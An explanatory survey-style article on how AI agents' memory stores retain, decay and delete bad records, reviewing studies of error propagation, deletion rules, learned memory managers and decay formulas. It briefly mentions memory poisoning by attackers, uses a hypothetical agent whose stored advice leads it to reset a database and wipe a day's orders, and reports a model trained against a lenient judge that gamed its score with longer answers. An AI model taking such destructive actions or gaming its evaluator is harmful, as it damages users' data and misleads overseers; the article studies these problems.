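# Forgetting, decay and recovery in the memory of AI agents

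## What does it mean for an AI agent to forget?

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a large language model, some tools (a web browser, a calendar, a command line), and a program that passes text between them. Many also keep records of past conversations and tasks and draw on them later. These agents can pick up a user's preferences or reuse an old solution without further training, but they can also repeat an error for months because it is in their records. Researchers who study forgetting in agents look for ways to remove the influence of a harmful record, and examine whether the agent's behaviour then returns to what it would have been without the record.

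When an agent has no lasting memory, its mistakes don't carry over to later tasks. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, points out that such an agent is easy to reason about, because it is behaving well if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls have permission. Once records persist, a clean prompt is much weaker evidence of good behavior, since a harmful record may have been in the store for weeks.

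### Where experience lodges

Experience can lodge in the text the model is reading now, in an external memory store, or in the model parameters.

The text the model is reading now, which engineers call the context, holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of recent tool calls. Its length is limited, and it normally disappears when the task ends. The memory store is a database outside the model. Each record in it might be a fact, a preference or a past task with its solution, and people can open the store, read it and edit it. The model parameters are the numbers inside the neural network that training changes. No separate entry for a single experience exists there, since training spreads its effect over a great many numbers that also serve other purposes. (Reinforcement learning agents often have a replay buffer too, a store of past experience that feeds further training.)

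In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of memory: parametric memory; token-level memory, which people can read as text; and latent memory, which consists of vectors or cached internal states that the model uses directly and people can hardly inspect. They warn that it is difficult to change or remove parametric memories precisely without side effects.

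These places matter because an agent can forget something in one and keep it in another. If a developer deletes a record while the agent is working on a task, the context may already contain a copy. If the record was used in training, its effect on the parameters remains. Experience can also move between places. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) cites MemGPT, an early memory system that moves the oldest messages from the context to long-term storage when space runs short. Those messages are no longer in front of the model, but a later search can bring them back.

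### Writing, retrieving and acting

Suppose a programming agent maintains the software of an online shop. The tests fail, the agent resets the database, and the tests pass. The real cause was a network fault that had cleared up by itself. The agent writes a record: "If the tests fail, reset the database." Three weeks later the tests fail again. The retrieval program finds the record in the memory store and places it in the context, and the model follows it. This time the reset wipes out a day's orders. The agent then writes up what it did, and the write-up may become another record.

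Hu and colleagues describe the cycle with formulas in which M is the contents of the store, o is the agent's current observation, and Q is the task. Retrieval computes m = R(M, o, Q), a few snippets of text, and the model then picks an action, a = π(o, m, Q). After the action, a formation step turns some of the results into candidate records. An evolution step then merges these with the store, resolves conflicts, and deletes records that look useless.

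The formula for the action includes the retrieved snippets m but not the store M. A record that the agent never retrieves therefore has no direct effect on what it does, even if the record is still in the store. The record can still have an indirect effect, because the evolution step may incorporate it into a summary that the agent does retrieve.

Most systems retrieve by comparing meanings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two lists match, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for lists that have nothing in common.

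The basic rule for choosing records is then:

score = retrieval weight × similarity

The retrieval weight is a number attached to each record, and the similarity measures how close the record is to the current query. The program ranks all records by score and shows the model the top K. The table gives the scores of three records in the shop agent's store for two queries. The similarities are invented.

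| Record | Similarity to "the tests fail" | Score with every weight at 1 | Score with the reset record at 0.5 | Similarity to "the database is slow" | Score with the reset record at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If the tests fail, reset the database" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "If the tests fail, read the error log" | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| "A full test run takes ten minutes" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

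With K = 2 and every weight at 1, the reset record ranks first when the tests fail. Cutting its weight to 0.5 lowers its score to 0.45 and moves it to third place. The model then receives the advice about the error log and the remark about the ten minutes, and the problem seems fixed. But if K is raised to 3, the reset record returns to the context, worded as firmly as before, because the weight affects only selection and the model does not normally receive it. The lower weight helps even less when the query is about the slow database. The other two records have little to do with that query, so the reset record still ranks first.

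For the failing tests, the reset record drops out of the top two if its weight falls below 0.60/0.90, or about 0.67. For the slow database, the weight must fall below 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. If no other record matches the query at all, the reset record stays in the top two at any weight above zero. A minimum score would help here. If the program excluded records scoring under 0.5, the reset record would stay out in both cases, though the model would then get no memories for the slow database. That may well be the better outcome, since Hu and colleagues identify the forced selection of K records as a source of noise.

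### Four kinds of bad record

The reset record is *mistaken*. It was wrong from the day the agent wrote it, because the agent took a coincidence for a cure.

An *outdated* record was once correct but no longer is. For example, a shop's supplier has moved, but the agent's memory still has the old address. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "temporal obsolescence" for stale facts that contradict recent updates, and recommends forgetting that takes time into account.

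An *irrelevant* record may be true, but it does harm when it is retrieved in place of something useful. *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which language models played the inhabitants of a small simulated town, gives an early example. Isabella, a café owner, was asked what she was passionate about. The model gave an uninformative answer when it worked from a summary of all her experiences, but when it had a few relevant memories instead, it answered that she liked making people feel welcome and planning events.

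A *planted* record comes from an attacker, and planting such records is called memory poisoning. Ding and colleagues stress that a record planted during one ordinary interaction may take effect long after that session ends.

What sort of forgetting could work depends on these differences. Age is a reasonable clue to whether an address is out of date, but not to whether the reset advice was ever sound, and a planted record may be the newest in the store. An irrelevant record can stay in the store, provided the system retrieves it only for questions it is relevant to. The text of a record seldom shows which kind it is. Provenance, the recorded origin of a memory, helps to tell the kinds apart, but Ding and colleagues find that systems tend to lose it when they condense many records into one summary.

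### Five operations

*Decay* lowers a record's retrieval weight as time passes or the record goes unused, but the record stays in the store word for word. The right query can still bring it up, so Ding and colleagues do not accept decay as a way to fulfill a user's deletion request.

*Replacement* overwrites an old record with a new one, so the advice about the error log takes the place of the advice about the reset. *Revocation* marks a record as no longer valid, so retrieval skips it but people can still look at it. Shi and colleagues give the example of Zep, a memory system that stores facts as a graph and marks a superseded fact with an invalidation time. *Deletion* removes the record from the store. Mem0, another memory system, has a delete command for outdated or contradictory facts.

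*Erasure* goes further than deletion by also removing everything derived from the record, such as summaries, embeddings and later records. This requires the system to track what each item was derived from, as *Generative Agents* did for the general conclusions its characters periodically drew from their observations. Each conclusion included pointers to the observations behind it.

A stronger operation is not always better, because the person or program that judges a record to be bad can be wrong. An operator can quickly undo a revocation but cannot undo a deletion without a backup. Hu and colleagues criticise early systems for destructive replacement, which erased useful history along with the error. They also note that rules such as "remove whatever has gone unused longest" may discard knowledge that is rarely needed but essential when it is, and that many designers avoid deletion altogether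 where storage is cheap.

All five operations act on the memory store and do not change what the model parameters hold from training. The corresponding operation for parameters is unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

### What counts as recovery

An agent can stop showing damage while the cause remains, so whether a repaired agent counts as recovered depends largely on what we compare it with.

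The least demanding comparison is with the no-memory baseline, the performance of the same agent with its memory switched off. An agent that scores below this baseline would do better without memory. Suppose the shop agent completes 60 of 100 tasks without memory, 80 with a sound store, and 50 once the reset record is added. A repair that raises the count to 62 puts the agent back above the baseline.

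The agent is still 18 tasks short of where it would have been. A stricter standard is that it should behave like an agent that never had the bad experience. To test this, researchers can run two copies of the agent through the same history, omitting the bad episode for one, and compare them. They need many runs because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. They also need to look beyond average scores, because two agents can both complete 80 tasks but fail at different ones, and the repaired agent's failures may be more serious.

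Even a perfect match on ordinary tasks can mislead if none of them retrieves the bad record. The strictest standard requires the behaviour to match even when the original cue returns. With its weight halved, the reset record passes a test made up of failing-test queries at K = 2, but fails when someone mentions a slow database. A serious test would therefore include queries close to the wording of the bad record, and queries for which the store has nothing better to offer. An agent has fully recovered only if it passes those too.

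### From the forgetting curve to agent memory

The practice of letting records fade comes from psychology. In *Memory* (1885), Hermann Ebbinghaus described experiments with himself as the only subject. He learned series of thirteen nonsense syllables by heart, waited between twenty minutes and 31 days, and learned them again. He measured memory by how much work he saved the second time. Relearning saved him half the original effort after an hour, about a third after a day, and about a fifth after a month. By then the loss was so slow that he expected the effect of the first learning to vanish completely only after an indefinitely long time.

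*Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) repeated the experiment with one subject, who spent 70 hours on it. The curve was similar except at 31 days, when the subject saved only about 4 per cent, compared with Ebbinghaus's 21 per cent.

As his method shows, someone who cannot recite a list may still relearn it faster than a newcomer would, so a failure to recall is poor evidence that nothing is left. The same caution applies to testing agents, because an agent may fail to retrieve a record with a low retrieval weight even though the record is still stored.

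Computer scientists first treated forgetting as a defect and later as a goal. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) traces this history from Ebbinghaus through catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old abilities while it trains on new data, to machine unlearning, where the loss is deliberate. Language agents with their own memory stores became part of this history in 2023.

*Generative Agents* appeared in April of that year. Each character had a list of observations in plain English, and each observation's score was the sum of three parts, all rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Recency shrank by half a per cent for every hour of game time since the last retrieval. Importance was a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model gave when the observation was added to the list. Relevance was cosine similarity to the current situation. Because the system added these parts rather than multiplying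 them, age alone could not rule out an observation. An observation with 0 for recency and 1 for each of the other parts totalled 2, which beat the 1.8 of a brand-new observation with 1 for recency and 0.4 for each of the others. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this scheme.

A month later, *MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) described a companion chatbot whose memories fade on a schedule explicitly modeled on Ebbinghaus's work. Retention falls exponentially with the time since a record was last recalled, and each recall makes the record more durable. Zhong and colleagues credit the exponential to Ebbinghaus, but as Murre and Dros recount, he fitted a power function in 1880 and a logarithmic one in 1885. An exponential with a fixed decay rate soon brings retention of an unused record close to zero, while the curve Ebbinghaus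 measured flattens out with a fifth retained. Zhong and colleagues do call their model exploratory and highly simplified.

They wanted a companion that would seem more natural. They tested the chatbot with 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversations, to see whether it recalled the right memories and answered suitably. Neither system was meant to repair bad records, and both make repair harder by refreshing a record whenever it is retrieved, even if it is wrong. The reset advice would stay fresh because it fits every query about failing tests. Designers have nonetheless kept the analogy. *FadeMem* (2026) also draws on the forgetting curve, and reports better retrieval and 45 per cent less storage.

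Recent surveys classify the methods developed since then in different ways. Hu and colleagues group them by the signal that triggers forgetting, which can be a record's age, how often the agent retrieves it, or an estimate of its importance that combines several signals. Shi and colleagues separate passive forgetting, which follows automatic rules, from active forgetting, which targets particular content and includes deletion, invalidation and unlearning. The first survey classes MemoryBank as importance-driven and the second classes it as passive. *FSFM* (2026) has four classes: passive decay, active deletion, safety-triggered forgetting and adaptive reinforcement. Apart from the safety-triggered class, these categories are based on how a system selects records to forget, not on how the agent behaves afterwards.

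Ding and colleagues counted how many of their 435 works deal with each stage in the life of a record. Of these, 269 deal with retrieval and 66 with forgetting. Only 27 offer any form of rollback, which means reversing a change to the store or undoing what the agent did because of a bad record. In the shop's case, rollback would have to restore the lost orders, which even complete erasure of the reset record cannot do.

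## Why do agents repeat stored mistakes, and does deleting them help?

When the tests fail, the shop agent resets the database because the model is shown a record of a reset that seemed to work. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely agents copy such records, then tested whether deleting some of them helps.

The experiments used three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in 2024. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about hospital patients. It worked through 2,392 questions, retrieving four records for each. AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It worked through 2,000 traffic scenes, retrieving one record for each, and succeeded when its path stayed, on average, within a set distance of the path in the dataset. An intrusion-detection agent identifies the type of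 attack from measurements of network traffic between connected devices. It worked through 1,200 cases, retrieving three records for each.

In all three, a record pairs a past task with what the agent did, and the model reads the retrieved records as worked examples. The record does not show whether the agent got the task right.

### Storing everything

Xiong and colleagues started each agent with a store of 100 or 180 examples and compared four policies for adding to it: add nothing, add every task the agent finished, add only the tasks a coarse judge approved, or add only those a strict judge approved. The coarse judge used a language model. The strict judge stood in for a human reviewer by comparing the agent's output with the correct answer in the dataset. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right and, in brackets, the number of records it ended with.

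| What the agent adds | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% (100) | 40.53% (180) | 60.25% (100) |
| Everything | 13.04% (2,411) | 32.48% (2,125) | 60.00% (1,300) |
| What the coarse judge approves | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.03% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| What the strict judge approves | 38.86% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |

On the health records and driving tasks, an agent that kept everything did worse than one that stopped learning after the first day. The success rate of the agent that kept everything stayed flat or fell during the run, while the agent with the strict judge kept improving. The size of the memory store explains little of this difference. In driving, the two judges produced stores of almost the same size, but the agents' success rates were 37 and 51 per cent.

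For health records, the coarse judge accepted any answer that the model had marked as complete. It admitted about 1,780 new records, although the agent answered only about 750 questions correctly, so more than half of the admitted records were wrong. The agent was still more than twice as accurate as the one that stored everything, presumably because unfinished attempts make especially bad examples.

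### Similar tasks, similar answers

Xiong and colleagues explain these results by the "experience-following property", which means that when the current task closely resembles the task in a retrieved record, the agent's output tends to closely resemble the output in that record. For health records, they measured how similar two questions were by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and how similar two answers were with a program that detects plagiarised code. The two kinds of similarity rose together in all three agents, and also in AgentDriver when it ran on the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

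The correlation alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Each point on the curves is a running average over all tasks so far, and a growing store offers closer matches, so part of the agreement could come from both averages rising together. A second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the records. For each driving scene, AgentDriver retrieved the same example as before, but Xiong and colleagues replaced its stored path with the correct one from the dataset. Any difference in success must then come from errors in the stored paths.

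From the start, the agents did worse with their own paths than with the correct ones. The gap widened over the run for the agent that stored everything and for the one with the coarse judge. It narrowed for the agent with the strict judge, which after roughly 2,000 scenes did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones. In another test, Xiong and colleagues added random noise to the starting examples and stopped the agent from storing anything new. Its success rate fell sharply within 500 scenes.

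They call the underlying process error propagation. The agent copies a wrong answer from a record, and if it stores the result, its memory then holds two wrong examples that can match the next similar task. The shop agent does this when it records its second reset.

A small calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose the agent retrieves one record per task and gets 30 per cent of tasks wrong when the record is correct, but 80 per cent wrong when the record is wrong. If a share q of the store is wrong, the agent's error rate is

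w = 0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.8 × q = 0.3 + 0.5q

With a perfect judge and a correct starting store, the share of wrong records, q, stays at 0 and the agent gets 30 per cent of answers wrong indefinitely. If the agent stores everything, q drifts towards the agent's error rate, w. Setting q equal to w gives w = 0.6, twice as many errors from the same model on the same kind of task. If the judge admits every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, q = 0.5w / (1 − 0.5w) and the error rate settles at about 44 per cent.

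### Deletion by use and by usefulness

A judge that screens new records does not remove bad ones already in memory. Xiong and colleagues therefore added three deletion rules and ran each with both judges.

Deletion by use removes records that the agent seldom retrieves. If N(t) is the number of times the agent has retrieved a record up to time t, and t′ is an earlier time, the program deletes the record when

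N(t) − N(t′) ≤ α

For the health-records agent, the program checked every 200 tasks with α = 0, so it deleted any record the agent had not retrieved in that time. For the other two agents, it checked every 300 tasks with α = 1. The rule resembles the decay schedules in MemoryBank and similar systems but is simpler, with a fixed cut-off instead of a gradual decline.

Deletion by usefulness looks at how the agent fared on the tasks for which it retrieved the record. The judge gives each of those tasks a score u. Once the agent has retrieved the record more than n times, the program deletes it when

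(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N) / N ≤ β

Here n was 5, and β was 0.7 for health records with the strict judge, 0.3 for health records with the coarse judge, and 0.5 for intrusion detection. In driving, where lower scores are better, the program deleted a record if the average error of its tasks exceeded a limit.

The published formula for the combined rule multiplies the two conditions, so a record must fail both tests before the program deletes it. Such a rule should delete fewer records than either rule alone, but the combined rule left the smallest stores in every experiment. The results fit a program that deletes a record when it fails either test.

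| Judge | Deletion rule | Health records | Driving | Intrusion detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | None | 31.35% (1,881) | 37.04% (1,161) | 60.67% (1,083) |
| Coarse | By use | 30.30% (379) | 36.39% (426) | 59.58% (163) |
| Coarse | By usefulness | 32.04% (1,818) | 34.02% (1,019) | 53.08% (1,115) |
| Coarse | Combined | 29.52% (377) | 35.63% (372) | 53.83% (160) |
| Strict | None | 38.89% (1,012) | 50.94% (1,178) | 63.33% (860) |
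| Strict | By use | 39.04% (302) | 50.94% (467) | 61.83% (148) |
| Strict | By usefulness | 42.65% (784) | 51.81% (846) | 67.67% (755) |
| Strict | Combined | 42.88% (248) | 49.81% (323) | 63.50% (82) |

(The paper gives the strict judge's result on health records without deletion as 38.86 per cent in one table and 38.89 in another.)

Deletion by use is a good way to save space. It removed between 60 and 85 per cent of the records and never lowered performance by more than two percentage points. It didn't noticeably improve performance either, because the agents had hardly ever retrieved the records it deleted. Neither this rule nor MemoryBank's decay would delete the reset record.

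With the strict judge, deleting records based on their usefulness helped the health-record agent answer about 90 more questions correctly and the intrusion-detection agent get about 50 more cases right. The driving agent gained about 17 scenes out of 2,000, which could be chance. With the coarse judge, the same rule led the intrusion-detection agent to get about 90 fewer cases right, well below the agent that never added a record. The health-record agent's small gain with the coarse judge, also about 17 answers, is no evidence that the rule works there.

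The rule with the strict judge also removed records that weren't plain errors. Xiong and colleagues compared tasks whose best-matching record was later deleted with tasks whose record stayed. Tasks in the two groups resembled their records about equally, but in the deleted group the agent's answers were much less like the stored ones. Xiong and colleagues call this misaligned experience replay. For example, two questions about patients can have almost the same wording but need quite different code, so a correct stored answer to one is no help with the other.

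This may also explain why the agent in the driving experiment eventually did better with its own surviving records than with correct paths in their place. The rule keeps examples that this model has used successfully, which are not necessarily the most accurate ones.

Xiong and colleagues also tested less favourable conditions. In one test, they sorted the tasks into three clusters and presented one cluster at a time, so the kind of work changed abruptly twice. Agents performed about as well as when the tasks were mixed, though on health records the combined rule did better than deletion by usefulness alone. A record can keep a high average usefulness from an earlier period, and a rule based on recent use helps remove it. In another test, they capped the health-record store at its starting size of 100, and the agent still did much better than with the original 100 examples.

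### Why the judge decides the outcome

The average in the usefulness rule measures how well the agent did while a record was in its context, not how much the record helped. Suppose the shop agent has the two records below, and the program deletes any record with an average of 0.5 or less. The numbers are invented.

| Record | Retrieved for | Successes with the record | Successes without it | Average usefulness | Result |
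|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Before changing the payment code, reproduce the fault in a test" | 10 payment faults | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | Deleted |
| "A full test run takes ten minutes" | 10 spelling corrections | 9 | 9 | 0.9 | Kept |

Payment faults are hard, so the advice about payments has a low average score and the program deletes it. Without the advice, the agent solves two of the next ten payment faults instead of four. The remark about the ten minutes has no effect, but the program keeps it because spelling corrections are easy and its average is high. A perfect judge would not prevent these errors, because every score in the table is already correct.

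The program needs the difference between the success rates with and without the record, which is 0.2 for the payment advice and 0 for the other record. It could estimate this difference by randomly withholding each record from some of the tasks it matches. This is slow, because reliably telling 40 per cent from 20 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 80 tasks with the record and 80 without it, for each record tested.

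A sound record can also be deleted by chance, because the first check comes after only six retrievals. With β at 0.7, a record needs five successes out of six to stay, so one whose tasks really succeed 80 per cent of the time has about a one in three chance of being deleted. EHRAgent also retrieves four records per task, and all four get the same score, so a sound record that often appears next to the reset advice would have the reset's failures counted against it.

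Given all this, it is a little surprising that the rule helped as much as it did. The strict judge's scores were at least accurate, so a record that repeatedly led the agent into the same mistake could not keep a high average score. A coarse judge removes that protection at two points, because its scores determine both which records enter the store and how useful they later appear.

On the intrusion-detection task, with the coarse judge and deletion by usefulness, the store grew from 100 records to 1,115, slightly more than without any deletion. The judge must therefore have approved at least 1,015 of the 1,200 new answers. The agent got only about 637 right, so at least 378 of the approved answers were wrong. Records that produce plausible wrong answers score well under such a judge and their copies enter the store, while records that lead to correct answers the judge does not recognise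 get low average scores and are deleted. Xiong and colleagues blame the language model's limited knowledge of the task and suggest training the judge on each task.

The strict results are a best case. Xiong and colleagues describe the strict judge as human evaluation, but it was a program that compared each output with the known correct answer. In the driving task, it used the same error limit that defined success in the final results. An agent at work has no such answer key, and a human reviewer would be slower and sometimes wrong.

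Some jobs offer partial substitutes, such as software tests or user complaints, but these need to be used with care. The tests passed after the shop agent's first reset, so a judge that relied on them would have approved the record. It would also have kept scoring the record well every time a network fault happened to clear up during a reset.

### Learning when to delete

Instead of using fixed thresholds, researchers can train a model to make the decision. In *Memory-R1*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to manage a store of facts from long conversations. For each new piece of information, the model can add, update or delete a record, or do nothing.

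A memory manager that only follows written instructions, without training, can delete true records. In one conversation, Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy and later mentions a second dog, Scout. The untrained manager took the new name for a contradiction, deleted two true records about Buddy and added one about Scout. An agent using that store would miscount Andrew's dogs. In another conversation, a woman who loves turtles says she is allergic to them, and the manager deleted the record that she loves them. Its instructions were to delete any record that a new fact contradicts, and it applied them too freely. The trained manager updated the records in both cases and lost no information.

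The manager learns by trial and error. It applies an operation to the store, and a second model, which stays fixed during this stage, uses the resulting store to answer a question about the conversation. If the answer exactly matches the known answer, the manager receives a reward, and training makes that operation more likely in similar situations. Nobody has to label individual deletions as right or wrong, and Yan and colleagues needed only 152 question-answer pairs. They separately trained the answering model to pick out the relevant records from the 60 it receives.

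On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations, a language-model judge accepted 62.7 per cent of the whole system's answers when it used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 45.7 per cent for Mem0. Much of the gain may have little to do with deletion. The score reflects both trained models and all four operations, and a version that only imitated operations and answers generated by GPT-5 reached 58.8 per cent.

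Yan and colleagues' method also needs an answer key, though only during training. A deletion affects the reward only if a training question needs the deleted record, so training does little to discourage the manager from deleting facts that no question covers. When they rewarded the answering model based on a language-model judge's score rather than exact matches, that score rose by six points, while the model's answers grew longer and shared fewer words with the correct ones. Longer answers are a mild side effect in conversation, but if an agent acts on its records, training it against a lenient judge could teach it to keep whatever looks convincing.

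### Deleting to fit a budget

Most forgetting in agents is meant only to keep the store small. *Forgetful but Faithful* (Alqithami, 2025) compares ways of doing this with a benchmark called FiFA, which simulates groups of 15 agents that chat, plan projects and handle crises over many sessions. The agents have room for between 2,000 and 32,000 tokens of memory (a token is a word or part of a word). The benchmark tests six policies for a full store: delete the oldest records, delete those unused for longest, delete those with the lowest estimated value per token (called priority decay), replace groups of records with summaries, combine several of these methods, or delete at random.

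The benchmark's published results conflict. In the abstract, the hybrid policy is the best, with an overall score of about 0.911. But in the table of overall results, which omits the summarising policy, the hybrid has the lowest score of the five policies listed (0.589) and random deletion has the highest (0.635). *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* cites the benchmark as evidence that policies such as priority decay preserve coherence and privacy without impairing function, which is a more favourable reading than this table supports.

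The scoring partly explains the odd ranking. It rewards policies that use little computation, and random deletion uses almost none. It also measures whether what an agent mentions about other people is correct, so an agent that hardly mentions anyone can score 100 per cent. Every policy did badly on goal completion, the measure closest to real usefulness, with scores ranging from 5.8 to 7.8 per cent.

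Random deletion also gave the most coherent conversations. Alqithami's explanation, which fits with experience-following, is that policies that protect frequently used records also protect stale ones, which the agent then retrieves repeatedly until it contradicts itself. Random deletion removes some of these stale records by chance. Its margin over priority decay is within the stated uncertainty, so the result is only suggestive, but it makes random deletion a useful control for testing more sophisticated policies.

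*Selective Forgetting* lacks that control. Its memory is a graph in which people, events and preferences are nodes, with links for the relations between them. Every node gets a score:

score = 0.35 × recency + 0.25 × frequency of access + 0.20 × number of links + 0.20 × newness

Recency halves every 90 days without access, newness halves every 1,000 turns of conversation, and the program scales the access and link counts logarithmically. It deletes nodes that score below 0.10, along with their links. One pass removed 9.8 per cent of the nodes in a graph of 27,021. The quality of answers to 500 questions hardly changed. The share judged correct went from 30.0 to 28.4 per cent, with a statistical uncertainty ranging from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 0.6. Deleting a tenth of the nodes at random might have done as well, and the researchers say they would run that comparison first if they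 had a larger budget.

In a separate test with one small graph per question, the graph produced 45 per cent correct answers, compared with 54 per cent for a plain list of conversation excerpts. The difference was largest for questions about what the assistant had said earlier (61 against 91 per cent), because breaking a statement into nodes and links loses the wording. The system also sometimes kept an old value when a newer one arrived, and pruning unpopular nodes would not fix this.

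None of the four terms in the score depends on whether a node is true. A false belief about an important customer would have many links and frequent, recent visits. The nodes most likely to be removed are those that nobody has mentioned for months, including any correction the agent stored once and never looked at again.

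## What does decay over time do to a bad memory?

Decay weakens every record on the same schedule, so a program doesn't have to judge whether a particular record is still worth keeping, as it would before deleting one. An error could therefore lose its influence without anyone noticing that it was an error. For the shop agent, though, fading only helps if something better replaces the reset advice in the context, which depends on the decay formula and the other records in the store.

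### The formulas

The simplest formula is exponential decay:

w(t) = w₀ × e^(−λt)

Here w₀ is the starting weight, t is the time since the start, and λ is the decay rate. Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) settled on a rate of 0.001 per hour in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*. Setting e^(−0.001t) to one half gives a half-life of ln 2 / 0.001, which is 693 hours or about 29 days. A quarter of the weight is left after 58 days and a twentieth after 125 days, but it never reaches zero.

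*Springdrift* (2026), a system for running agents over long periods, uses the same curve with a half-life of 30 days. It calculates the decay only when the agent reads a fact and never changes the stored number, so an operator who finds the half-life too short can lengthen it, and every fact immediately has the value it would have had under the new setting.

The Weibull form, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* recommends, adds a second parameter:

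w(t) = e^(−(t/η)^κ)

The scale η sets how long a record lasts. When t reaches η, the weight has fallen to 37 per cent, whatever κ is. The shape κ sets how the loss is spread over time. At κ = 1, the formula is ordinary exponential decay. Below 1, a record loses weight quickly at first and then more slowly, rather like the curve Ebbinghaus measured. Above 1, the weight holds for a while and then drops.

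*FadeMem* makes the rate depend on importance:

λ = λ_base × e^(−μI)

I is the record's importance, and μ controls how strongly importance slows the decay. The system keeps important records in a slower-decaying layer, with a shape parameter of 0.8, and the rest in a faster one, with a shape parameter of 1.2. With a base rate of 0.1 and time in days, a record with an importance of 0 has a half-life of 11.25 days in the slower layer and 5.02 days in the faster one. If μ were 1, a record with an importance of 1 would have a half-life of 39 days in the slower layer.

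Finally, using a record renews it. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) implements the rule of Zhong and colleagues with a weight of e^(−t/S), where t is the number of days since the agent last used the record and S is the record's strength, which starts at 1. Each use resets t to zero and adds 1 to S. The weight of a record that is never used falls below 0.05 after three days, while that of a record used 30 times takes 93 days from the last use.

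### Waiting does not change the order

Suppose the shop agent eventually stores a correction: "Failing tests often come from a network fault, so run them again." For the query "the tests fail", the reset advice has a similarity of 0.90 and the correction 0.75. Both records' weights decay at 0.001 per hour, or 0.024 per day, and the program ranks records by weight times similarity. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) uses the same ranking but lowers the weight of suspicious records rather than old ones.

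If the correction is d days newer than the reset advice, then t days after the agent stored the reset advice the scores are

reset advice: 0.90 × e^(−0.024t)

correction: 0.75 × e^(−0.024(t − d))

Dividing the second by the first gives

(0.75 / 0.90) × e^(0.024d) = 0.83 × e^(0.024d)

The ratio does not depend on the time t, so decay gives the newer record a fixed advantage that does not grow with waiting. If the correction is 10 days newer than the reset advice, its advantage is e^0.24, or 1.27, which makes the ratio 1.06 and keeps it permanently above the reset advice. If it is only 2 days newer, its advantage is 1.05, the ratio is 0.87, and it stays below the reset advice. The break-even point is 7.6 days.

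Decay over time lets newer records outrank older ones, but the newer records aren't necessarily better. A record that an attacker planted this morning has the largest advantage because it has decayed the least.

Many systems add recency to similarity instead. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × recency

where recency decays exponentially. With α at one half, the order depends simply on similarity plus recency. The correction that is 10 days newer then leads as long as its advantage in recency exceeds the 0.15 it lacks in similarity:

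(e^0.24 − 1) × e^(−0.024t) > 0.15

This holds until t is about 25 days, 15 days after the agent stored the correction. The reset advice then scores higher again, because both recency terms shrink towards zero while the gap in similarity stays the same. *Generative Agents* avoided this by rescaling recency so that the stalest record always had 0 and the freshest 1. This cancels the shrinkage, so the order of a fixed set of records is again permanent.

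The Weibull form does let the order change when κ differs from 1. The table uses the same two similarities, a scale of 1,000 hours, and time in days since the correction was written.

| Shape κ | Correction 2 days newer | Correction 10 days newer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Leads for under two hours | Leads for 13 days |
| 1 (exponential) | Never leads | Always leads |
| 2 | Leads from day 78 on | Leads from day 11 on |

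With κ at 2, the newer record gains weight relative to the older one as time passes, though this can happen too late to matter. By day 78 both records have lost about 97 per cent of their weight, and almost any fresh record would outrank them. With κ at 0.5, the difference in age matters less and less, and the old error eventually outranks the newer record again.

### Cut-offs and unequal rates

A cut-off removes a faded record from consideration. *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026) sorts records into five states, from active (above 0.8) to forgotten (0.05 or less). At the decay rate of 0.001 per hour, the reset advice would count as forgotten after 125 days, and a correction 2 days newer would be forgotten 2 days later. For those 2 days, the agent would have only the correction. After that it would have neither, which is still better than having only the reset advice.

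A cut-off on the whole score can have a worse result. If the program ignores everything that scores below 0.5, the reset advice drops out 24 days after the agent stored it, but the correction drops out after 17 days because its similarity is lower. If the agent stored the correction 2 days after the advice, it then has the error without the correction for about five days.

Unequal rates have a larger effect because they change the ratio of the two scores every day, so the outcome depends on how the program assigns them. If the correction had twice the half-life of the reset advice, even the correction that is 2 days newer would score higher by day 14. If the reset advice had the longer half-life, the correction that is 10 days newer would never score higher.

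*FadeMem* calculates a record's importance from how relevant it is to recent conversation, how often the agent uses it, and how new it is. In a simulated month, 23 per cent of the records that began with low importance moved to the slower-decaying layer because the agent accessed them often. *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) roughly halves a record's decay rate once the record has matched about 50 queries. The reset advice comes up whenever the tests fail, so it would decay more slowly under both systems.

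### Why a well-used error stays strong

When retrieving a record restarts its decay, a correction can lose the advantage of being newer than the bad record. An agent is most likely to write a correction just after a mistake, when it has just retrieved the bad record and so restarted its decay. The reset advice may be months old, but the correction starts with almost no advantage over it. The next time the tests fail, the reset advice ranks first. If the agent retrieves only one record, that retrieval renews the reset advice again while the correction continues to decay.

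If the agent retrieves two records, it renews both. Their ratio stays at about 0.83, and the model reads two contradictory instructions each time.

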